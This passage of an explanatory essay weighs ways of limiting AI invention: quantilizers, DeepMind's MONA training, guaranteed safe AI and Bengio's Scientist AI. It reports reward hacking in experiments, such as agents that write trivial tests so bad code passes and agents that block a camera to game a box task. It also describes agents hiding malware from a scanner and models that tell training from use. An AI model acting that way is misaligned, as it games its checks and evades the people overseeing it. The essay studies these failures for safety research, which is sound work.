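Checking that a proof is valid also doesn't show how its author obtained it. Two mathematicians working on Navier-Stokes alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. Investigating such a claim would mean examining records of what the people and the model did.

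### Correct and dangerous

A checker tests only the property it was written for. Suppose a model discovered a fast way to factor very large numbers and proved in Lean that it works. The proof would pass, and much of the encryption that protects online banking would become useless.

In drug discovery, the checker itself can make the system dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with their drug-discovery company's software. A generator proposes molecules, and trained models score them. The score normally rewards a molecule's predicted effect on a disease and penalises its predicted toxicity. For a conference on how people might misuse new science, the researchers reversed the toxicity term so that the score rewarded predicted toxicity.

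Some invented numbers show how much this changes:

| Candidate | Predicted benefit | Predicted toxicity | Normal score (benefit − toxicity) | Reversed score (benefit + toxicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| C | 7 | 9 | −2 | 16 |

The candidates are the same, but their order is reversed. In less than six hours, the real system proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that the models predicted would be even more toxic.

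The researchers did not make any of these molecules, and the predictions may be wrong for many of them. Someone who wanted to cause harm would also have to produce the substance, which takes skill and materials. Even so, the experiment supports the weak form of the inseparability claim for this kind of system, because a program that can predict toxicity well enough to avoid toxic molecules can also search for them. The company cannot solve this by deleting the toxicity models, because it needs them to make safe medicines.

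The experiment does not support the strong form, since the software looked for poisons only because people changed its score. A checker can protect users from a generator's bad ideas, but not from a person who controls the checker. Companies that run such systems therefore need to restrict who can edit the score and keep a record of changes.

### Inventions without a quick test

Checking works well for AlphaEvolve because a computer can score each proposal quickly. Most inventions are harder to test. A new drug may need years of clinical trials, and no one can be sure how a new material will age without waiting. Even in mathematics, there is often no quick test. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

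Designers usually replace the slow test with a quick one, such as a simulation or a trained model. The quick test's mistakes matter more when the generator is inventive. Suppose a generator proposes 10,000 drugs, of which ten really work, and the quick test passes all ten along with 1 per cent of the others. About 110 drugs pass, and only one in eleven of them works. If the generator also learns from the test, it will get better at producing the kinds of failure that the test misses, so the proportion of passing drugs that work may fall over time.

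A second test would help if it made different mistakes and the generator could not learn from it. If it also passed 1 per cent of the bad drugs, only about one bad drug would remain. But extra tests also reject good candidates. If each test wrongly rejected a fifth of the drugs that work, on average only 6.4 of the ten would pass both. The most unusual ones might be the most likely to fail, because simulations and trained models are least reliable on cases unlike those they were built from.

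### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending formal checking to what AI systems do in the world. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* must produce an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

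Suppose an AI system runs a reservoir. The world model contains one equation:

tomorrow's level = today's level + inflow − release

It also assumes that inflow is never more than 10 units a day. The safety specification is that the level must never exceed 100 units, at which point the valley floods. The verifier approves a release only if

today's level + 10 − release ≤ 100

At a level of 95, the system must release at least 5 units. If the reservoir starts at a safe level and every release passes this test, it can never overflow, so the system is free to invent unusual schedules that generate more electricity or save more water for the summer. If the dam can release up to 20 units a day, a safe choice is always available.

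Suppose a storm brings 20 units of water when the level is 95 and the system has released only 5. The level reaches 110 and the valley floods, even though the proof contains no error. The engineers could assume an inflow of 20 instead, but then the system would have to release 15 units whenever the level was 95, and farmers would lose water they might need later.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of harm, rather than a certainty that none will occur. The engineers might estimate that the inflow exceeds 10 units on one day in 10,000. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one such day in ten years is about 31 per cent. The engineers can decide whether to accept that risk or keep the level lower. Such an estimate is more useful than a vague assurance, but only if it is accurate, which is doubtful when the climate is changing.

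The main objection is that a proof is about a model, and nobody can prove that a model describes the world correctly. The computer scientist Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and adds that people often cannot measure the starting conditions well enough. In computer security, for example, researchers proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. In 2018, other researchers disclosed that many processors leak secrets through the timing of their internal operations. The proof had assumed that the hardware worked as described and did not cover such leaks. It was still valuable because it ruled out whole classes of programming error.

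Writing the specification is a second difficulty. "The water stays below 100 units" is easy to specify, but "nobody comes to harm" is not, as the attempts to design a general harm filter show. The approach is therefore most promising for narrow tasks with well-understood physics. Dalrymple and his colleagues hope that AI systems will help write larger models and specifications for people to review. This review would probably be hard, judging by the arguments over Navier-Stokes and Yang-Mills, where experts disagreed with the company about what a formal proof had shown, even though the subject was pure mathematics rather than a hospital or a power grid.

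Since 2024, the most visible progress has been in producing proofs. AlphaProof could not formalise the four-dimensional Kakeya result in 2025, but a year later OpenAI released Lean code for a large share of several hundred results. This weakens the old objection that formal proofs take too much expert labour to be practical. World models have no equivalent of Lean to check them, because somebody has to find out how the world behaves. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to develop the approach for uses such as balancing an electricity grid. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a guarantee for a general agent with access to the open world.

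The approach also limits invention in a way that Lean does not. A mathematician can define a new object and prove theorems about it straight away, but a guarantee about the physical world can cover only effects that the world model includes. Suppose the reservoir system proposed planting trees upstream to slow the water after heavy rain. The plan might be excellent, but the model contains only levels, inflows and releases, so the verifier could not approve it. Hydrologists would first have to plant some trees, measure the effect and add it to the model.

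## Can limited optimisation still find new ideas?

Designers can check what a search finds, and they can also limit how hard it optimises. A system that pushes its score as high as possible tends to exploit any flaw in the score. One that stops short of the maximum should do less damage, though it may also miss the best inventions. Two methods make this trade-off precise enough to calculate. Quantilizers limit how far a system's choices can depart from ordinary ones, and a training method called MONA limits how far ahead an agent learns to plan.

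### A random pick from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer needs a score for each possible plan and a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a competent person, would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by score and keeps plans from the top down until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q. Then it picks one of these plans at random, with probability proportional to its base probability.

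Suppose a charity wants to raise money, and the base distribution describes what experienced fundraisers would do. Nearly all of them are honest.

| Plan | Money raised | Base | Quantilizer, q = 10% | Quantilizer, q = 1% | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to past donors | £20,000 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold an auction | £40,000 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask local firms to match each gift | £60,000 | 9% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
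| Turn an old bus into a travelling shop | £90,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 90% | 0 |
| Charge donors' cards twice | £500,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

A system that maximises the money always fraudulently charges the cards twice. With q at 10 per cent, the quantilizer usually asks firms to match gifts, a better plan than the typical fundraiser's, but it charges the cards twice 1 per cent of the time. As q shrinks, it behaves more like the maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer with a human base as a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

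### A ceiling on the risk

Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer drops the low-scoring plans and divides the probabilities of the rest by q. A plan on the borderline gets a smaller share. So for every plan,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is zero or more. The expected harm from the quantilizer is

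Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm from the base distribution, so a quantilizer is, on average, at most 1/q times as harmful as the trusted source. If the trusted source would cause a particular disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q of 1 per cent would cause it at most 100 times as often, or one time in ten thousand.

The designers do not need to know what c is. This ceiling covers every kind of harm that the base rarely causes, including kinds nobody has thought of. The factory manager in the earlier example, by contrast, had to identify each exhausting plan before she could penalise it.

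Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. Because the guarantee covers every possible harm, it must hold even if only one plan is harmful, whichever plan that is. No plan a can therefore have a probability above D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within these limits by giving the best plan as much probability as its limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

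The usual method of preference training also keeps a language model near its starting point, but it doesn't limit how many times more likely an answer can become. By the formula given earlier, it multiplies the probability of an answer with score r by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Suppose a disastrous answer has a starting probability of one in a million, but a flaw in the scoring gives it a score 20β higher than every other answer. Its probability relative to the others rises by a factor of about 485 million, so after rescaling the model gives the disastrous answer more than 99 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with q of 1 per cent would still give it at most one time in ten thousand. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the same criticism of algorithms that add a reward for imitating people to a reward for a high score, since their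 losses can be unlimited.

### The price in new ideas

The same ceiling applies to good ideas. The table gives the highest probability a quantilizer can assign to a plan and the average score it achieves if the base plans' scores follow a bell curve.

| | In the base | q = 10% | q = 1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual idea | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | certain | certain |
| A very rare idea | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | certain |
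| An almost unthinkable idea | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| A disaster | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | 0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

A quantilizer can make a good but uncommon idea its usual choice. It helps little with ideas the base would almost never produce, and it cannot choose an idea with a base probability of zero. The second row uses the odds Google gave for a human player choosing Move 37. To play such a move reliably, a quantilizer based on human players would need a q of 0.01 per cent, which would also allow the disaster to happen one time in a hundred.

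The last row is more encouraging, because lowering q from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent makes the ceiling on risk 100 times higher but raises the average score only from 2.7 to 4.0. For tasks with scores like these, such as scheduling deliveries, designers lose little by keeping q fairly large. The trade-off is less favourable for quantilizers when a single discovery is worth more than thousands of ordinary good plans, as in drug research.

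Designers who want more novelty could also change the base distribution. One modelled on researchers known for odd ideas might make a certain breakthrough a thousand times more likely before the quantilizer selects anything. It might also make some accidents more likely, but breakthroughs can become more likely without accidents doing so. Modelling the base on adventurous but careful researchers may therefore be a better way to get new ideas than lowering q.

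### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee is only as good as the base, as MIRI acknowledges. Nobody has a complete list of the plans a careful person might choose, with the probability of each. A language model trained on human writing is an obvious substitute. A designer could draw 100 plans from it and use the best one. A plan is at most 100 times as likely to appear in 100 draws as in one, so this method has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with q of 1 per cent. But people write about crimes and disasters as well as sensible plans, and a ceiling of 100 times the model's rate of harmful plans is reassuring only if that rate is tiny.

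LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If a quantilizer with q of 10 per cent makes ten decisions, each action can be ten times more likely than in the base distribution, so a particular sequence of ten can be 10¹⁰ times more likely. A fraud of ten innocent-looking steps could become common. Designers can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a whole ten-step plan at once, which brings the factor back to ten, though small risks still add up over thousands of plans.

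A less obvious condition is that c is never negative. Suppose half of the base's plans have an unmeasured side effect worth +10 and the other half have one worth −10. The average is zero, but if the highest-scoring plans all come from the −10 half, the quantilizer does 10 units of harm every time. Carey proves that when unmeasured effects can be unlimited in both directions, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and the safest choice is to imitate the base.

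Carey also tried quantilizers in three simple games, using recordings of human players as the base and giving the agents a flawed score:

- A car in a valley had to finish quickly, but its score rewarded being far to the right. An agent trained to maximise the score stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score rewarded leaning forwards. The maximiser leaned until it fell over.
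- A pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it would bounce forever. The maximiser trapped it.

The quantilizers did better than the maximisers at what the designer really wanted in all three games. In the hopping game, the quantilizer with q of 1 per cent also did much better than an agent that imitated the human players, but quantilizers with a larger q were hardly better than the imitator. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Only the pinball game met the conditions of the guarantee, so the theory did not predict well where the method would do best.

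These experiments are small, and the agents only approximated quantilizers because they had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games. The results are reasonable evidence that quantilizers resist reward hacking, but in two of the three games, the quantilizers found nothing better than what people were already doing.

### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits an AI system's planning rather than how unusual its ideas can be. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025) designed it to prevent *multi-step* reward hacks, which are undesired strategies that need at least two steps to get a high score. For example, a software agent might first write weak tests and then write bad code that passes them.

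In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent to choose the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward for one step, E is an average over possible outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If an early action makes a large reward possible later, training makes that action more likely, even if nobody understands why it helps.

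MONA replaces everything after the first term with a forecast. The agent learns to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + f(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where f comes from an overseer, the person or model that judges the agent's actions. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

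Suppose the agent that writes tests and then code earns 1 point for ten copies of a trivial test, because each copy is correct, and also 1 point for ten varied tests. It can expect another 1 point for its code if the tests are trivial and 0.7 if they are varied. Ordinary training adds the scores for tests and code, so it favours the trivial tests by 2 points to 1.7. MONA compares only the test scores, which are equal, so it gives the agent no reason to make its tests worse. If the overseer sees that varied tests are more useful and adds 0.2 points for them, MONA favours the varied tests.

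Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later situation and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the only rewards that count for an action are the immediate reward and the overseer's forecast, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the action's immediate result.

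The theorem is useful because it does not require the overseer to recognise a hack. But it concerns what training rewards, which is not the same as what an agent will do. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways an agent could still misbehave:

- It could cheat in a single step, for instance by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.
- It could mislead the overseer about how useful an action will be.
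- It could stumble on the first part of a hack by accident, if that part happens to earn a good reward.
- It could have picked up bad tendencies elsewhere, because MONA removes only the incentive that comes from its own training.

### Tests and cameras

In the main experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so it would have room to improve. They used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method.

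After about 500 training steps, the agents trained in the ordinary way were hacking. Asked to sort a list of numbers, one wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. A MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA agents scored lower during training but did better on a separate set of good tests that neither group had seen. Both groups had tried the hack while exploring, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

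A second experiment used a simulated 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. If the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could put both boxes in. An intended solution that took 10 steps would score 0.9, and a hack that took 30 would score 1.7.

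In a version with neural networks, the agent hacked 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training and did the intended task 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. MONA also stopped the hacking in an agent that the researchers had set up to always hack at the start of training.

The grid let the researchers try settings between the two methods, in which the agent learns from rewards a few steps ahead and relies on the overseer's forecast after that. Looking further ahead made the agent better at the task when the forecasts were poor, but it also made hacking more likely. Even with very noisy forecasts, they could find a distance at which the agent performed well without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent could safely look further ahead. Designers of a real system would have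 to choose this distance without knowing how many steps the shortest hack takes.

A third experiment, on loan applications, gave a similar result, with ordinary training teaching a multi-step hack and MONA avoiding it.

These results support the claim that MONA removes a particular incentive, but they are less informative about invention. In all three experiments, the strategy lost under MONA was a hack, so by design no good ideas were lost. In the grid experiment, the researchers computed the overseer's forecasts from a perfect solution, so the forecasts already reflected the best actions. To measure how many good ideas MONA loses, researchers would need to include some excellent strategies that the overseer underrates and count how many each method finds.

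### Excellent but incomprehensible

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent will not learn strategies its overseer cannot understand, whether they are harmful or very good. They say Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA because the foresight behind it surprised people. Designers have to trade off an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" against the strength of the evidence that its actions will do good.

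The best amount of optimisation depends on the stakes. Suppose that, out of every 100 opaque strategies an agent learns through ordinary training, 95 gain a company £1 million each and 5 are harmful. If each harmful strategy costs £10 million, the company gains £45 million overall, and giving up the opaque strategies would be a mistake. If each costs £100 million, the company loses £405 million. In practice, nobody knows these numbers beforehand, and people cannot easily tell which opaque strategies are harmful.

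For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and that better monitoring should come first. That view looks less secure since 2026, when OpenAI discovered some of its agents' violations only months after they happened. MONA would have helped only if the agents had learned this behaviour from training on later rewards, which nobody has established.

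They do see a case for using MONA earlier where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. Suppose an agent that has to earn money learns to send emails with malicious software, and its developers penalise it whenever a scanner catches one. Ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing a file doesn't make the email look more useful to the overseer.

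Limiting optimisation also sacrifices less than it first appears to, because people can recognise many ideas they could not have had. Suppose a chess coach can accurately judge how well she would do from any position. An agent that always moves to the position she rates highest will do at least as well as she would, since her own choice is one of its options. It will do better whenever she would have overlooked a stronger move. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this, so MONA can in principle outperform the expert who oversees it.

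MONA and quantilizers exclude different inventions. A quantilizer rarely picks an idea that its base distribution would almost never produce, even if everyone would see its merit immediately. An agent trained with MONA can learn such an idea once it has tried it, but the training doesn't reward ideas whose merit the overseer can't see. MONA is clearly the better restriction for an inventor whose best ideas are obvious in hindsight. Neither is much use for ideas that are improbable and would also look pointless when proposed, such as an air conditioner in the eleventh century.

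### Can overseers learn to approve more?

An agent could explain its idea before the overseer judges it. Farquhar and colleagues allow this because an explanation is not an observed outcome, so MONA's main protection stays in place. A good explanation could help the overseer understand a strategy that would otherwise be incomprehensible. But the agent would also learn which explanations win approval, including false ones, which makes single-step cheating more likely. Explanations help most when the overseer can verify them, as with a proof or a short sequence of chess moves.

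The overseer could also consult a research team, hold a tournament or set up a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well a plan will work. She can spend months on this because the forecasts are needed only during training. An overseer with a modern Go program could easily have approved Move 37, so whether an idea counts as incomprehensible depends partly on her tools.

Farquhar and colleagues set out a range of possible overseers, roughly from the safest to the most permissive:

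| How the overseer judges an action | New ideas that can pass | Hacks that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help her finish the task herself | Only those she could carry out | Few |
| Predicts whether it would help the agent finish | Those whose usefulness she can see | Those that fool her in one step |
| Asks a stronger forecaster | Those the forecaster understands | Also those the forecaster expects to succeed but does not mention |
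| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and looks at the result | Those that work in the simulator | Those that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world and looks at the result | All that score well | All that score well |

In the third row, traders in a prediction market make money by forecasting the agent's score. If they notice that a plan sets up a hack, they will correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will approve the plan without knowing why the predicted score is high. She can reduce this risk by asking the traders whether she would approve of the result if she understood it, but she then needs a way to reward honest answers.

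Judging an agent by results makes hacking possible again, even if the agent never finishes the task itself. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed the task, and the researchers used its result as the overseer's forecast. The trained agent learned to nudge the copy into completing the hack. This is a problem for invention, because trying an idea is often the only way to find out whether it works.

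In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test more realistic overseers in the grid with the camera, replacing the perfect forecasts with two simple models trained on examples. One predicted the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of a hack, and the difference between them was the agent's reward. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with perfect forecasts.

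This looks like a very large loss of performance in exchange for safety, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The best run had 1,536 training steps, while the original runs had about a million, and most settings had only one run. The agent may have needed more practice. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe. With full-length training, the agent might learn the task, or it might find mistakes in the two models and start hacking again.

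## Can a system invent without acting in the world?

Quantilizers and MONA restrain a system that still chooses actions. A more drastic approach is to build a system that only proposes ideas and leave people to test them. Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop such a system. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he rejects the view that people need AI agents to get AI's benefits. If he is right, even the weak form of the inseparability claim is false for such a system, because without any means of acting, it cannot act outside its bounds.

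### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an earlier proposal of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could be a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources, rather than the single agent with long-term plans that many researchers imagined. For a bridge, one service could propose designs, another could calculate the loads and a third could look for flaws. People would then choose a design, and none of the services would need to have the goal of getting the bridge built.

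Drexler applied the same idea to AI research. If separate services design, train and test new AI components, AI can improve quickly without any agent that improves itself.

The weakness of this plan is that people can join the services together again. A company that lets one program call all the services and act on their results has built an agent. Drexler accepted that people could build agents, but he thought very advanced abilities were possible without them. He may be right, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) observes that the leading companies increasingly focus on general agents anyway.

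### Three ingredients of agency

Bengio's own design, Scientist AI, is based on breaking agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but cannot move, may be highly intelligent but has almost no affordances. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another.

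A forecaster who tries only to give accurate probabilities of rain has no preference about the weather or the forecast. If her employer punishes her twice as much for missing rain as for missing sunshine, she has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. Bengio and colleagues count a similar bias in a trained program as a simple kind of goal-directedness.

They argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of these would prevent most such disasters. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it can only answer questions with probabilities and is meant to have no goals. It learns from a fixed set of data and gets no reward for anything that happens after it answers. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden plan to develop.

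### From dead fish to an experiment

Scientist AI has two main parts. The *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and the *inference machine* uses them to answer questions. The world model resembles the one in guaranteed safe AI, but it contains many rival theories instead of a single description.

Suppose fish die in a lake every July and a biologist wants to know why. She gives the system her measurements and a statement from local farmers that their pesticide never reaches the water. The system treats the measurements as facts but records the statement only as something the farmers said. This step, which LawZero calls contextualisation, lets the system learn from what people write without assuming that it is true.

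The world model then gives each theory a weight, using Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

L is the length of the theory in bits, so each extra bit halves its starting probability. The second factor is how probable the theory makes the data. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Theory | Length | Probability of the data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm water holds too little oxygen | 10 bits | 0.2 | 40% |
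| Pesticide washes in from the farms | 11 bits | 0.4 | 40% |
| Fertiliser feeds algae, which use up oxygen as they rot | 13 bits | 0.8 | 20% |

The algae theory starts out one-eighth as probable as the heat theory, but the data are four times as probable under it, so it ends up with half the heat theory's weight.

The biologist asks whether pumping air into a netted-off part of the lake would save the fish there. Suppose the chance that this would work is 90 per cent if either oxygen theory is right and 10 per cent if the pesticide theory is right. The inference machine averages these chances, weighted by the probability of the theories, and outputs 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 per cent.

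To suggest an experiment, the system looks for the one that should tell her most about which theory is right. The expected gain in information is

H(result) − average of H(result | theory)

where H measures uncertainty, from 0 bits for a certain result to 1 bit for an even chance. For the air pump, this is 0.98 − 0.47, or 0.51 bits. Counting the dead fish again next July gains nothing, because all three theories predict the same count. Adding the pesticide to a clean pond might also gain 0.51 bits, but it would probably kill the fish, so a separate safety check should reject it.

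If the biologist installs the pump and the fish survive, the weights change to 62 per cent for heat, 7 per cent for pesticide and 31 per cent for algae. The next experiment should distinguish between heat and algae as causes. The system has helped to solve the problem, although only the biologist has acted on the lake.

There are far too many possible experiments to compare one by one, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate generator that favours informative ones. The generator would learn from results that the system simulates with its own theories, so it would get no reward from real events.

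### Where do the new theories come from?

The calculation can weigh theories only after the system has generated them. If a parasite is killing the fish and no theory mentions parasites, the weights on the other theories will still add up to 100 per cent. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, because a searcher can guess where the next peak might be but can never be sure she has found them all. They suggest starting with every theory that scientists have already proposed, which keeps known theories from being overlooked but doesn't produce new ones.

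*The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, assigns invention to a generator that is free to make misleading or even self-serving arguments. A neutral estimator then estimates how probable the generator's claims are. AlphaEvolve has the same division between generator and checker, but its checker uses an exact test instead of an estimate of truth.

The formula penalises theories for their length rather than their strangeness, so in that respect the design loses little novelty. But a theory's length depends on the language used to express it. A theory that needs a new concept may be long when written in existing terms, as an explanation of infection would have been before anyone had a word for germs. The preference for short theories could therefore count against the ideas that Boden calls transformational, unless they explain enough data to make up for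 their length.

### A judge of other systems' actions

People may build agents despite the risks, so Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail works in three steps:

1. It considers the plausible meanings of a safety rule. If the rule is "do not harm wildlife", for example, it considers whether insects count.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of those meanings.
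3. It blocks the action if the probability is too high.

The same check applies to the system's own answers. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system privately estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that revealing that estimate would lead to harm, compares this with the risk of harm if it doesn't answer, and refuses. If the risk without an answer were 1 per cent, for instance, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

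Such a judge could recognise a harmful plan that nobody had listed, but it would also block some good ideas. For example, it might reject a new treatment that looks dangerous under one plausible theory because nobody has the evidence to rule that theory out.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, points out that the guardrail must also predict how people will behave. A physical model might predict that a new pesticide breaks down safely in soil but fail to predict that farmers will use ten times the recommended amount. Worden believes that Bengio intends to include the social world. He also argues that nobody can establish how a large neural network will behave in untested cases, so the world model should be conventional software, whereas Bengio's inference machine is a neural network. Worden's alternative would be easier to verify, though it is hard to see how programmers could write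 down enough about human society.

### What LawZero has published

LawZero has mostly published designs and theory so far. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the system as a work in progress. Another LawZero study found that language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each.

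The most ambitious publication is a formal safety case from July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective and prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

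They expect R to be tiny because causing a major disaster would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a disaster required a predictor to give the wrong answer to 30 particular yes-or-no questions about safety. If it guessed each one independently, the chance of getting all 30 wrong would be 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

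The bound is valid under its assumptions, but nobody has measured C or R for a real system. The mistakes also might not be independent, since a single misconception about chemistry could cause all 30. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the dangerous share could be much larger if harmful errors coincide with changes that barely affect how well a predictor fits the data. Their analysis also excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. The argument depends on contextualisation, for which they give requirements but no finished method.

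LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced this work as a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI. That seems premature without a system people can test. In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio explains that LawZero has moved to shorter-term goals because AI is advancing faster than he expected. It now wants to show that AI can be trained in a way that doesn't almost always lead to reward hacking.

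### Google's AI co-scientist

Other systems already propose ideas for people to test. *Towards an AI co-scientist*, by Gottweis and colleagues, describes one that Google introduced in February 2025. A scientist describes a problem in ordinary language, and several copies of the Gemini language model work on it. Some search the literature and propose hypotheses, while others criticise those hypotheses. The system compares the hypotheses in a tournament, revises the best ones and repeats the process. It has no laboratory, so people run the experiments.

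José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested the AI co-scientist on a question they had already answered but not yet published. They study small pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside protein shells, and they wanted to know how the same pieces get into many different species. After years of work, they had found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and each kind of tail lets the DNA enter different bacteria. The system ranked this explanation first after two days.

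The team's experiments were unpublished, so the system could not have read the answer, which made this a good check. But *New Scientist* (2025) reported that the researchers had given the system their own 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The researchers then thought the tails had to come from viruses in the same cell, and the system may have succeeded because it overlooked this supposed limit. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer were already published and that the system had put them together.

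In Boden's terms, this is combination, but it was still useful because experts had not made the connection from the same literature. Penadés also told the BBC that another of the system's hypotheses was new to his team and that they had begun investigating it. The system's suggestions on liver scarring look less original. Some of the drugs it led to worked in laboratory tissue, but a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that these drugs were already well known to reduce scarring.

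The AI co-scientist case shows that a system can contribute to a discovery without access to a laboratory. It doesn't show that a system can do so without goals, because the co-scientist runs on Gemini, an ordinary language model that Google trained partly with rewards. The case therefore tests only one part of Bengio's design, the removal of affordances.

### Does choosing an experiment need a goal?

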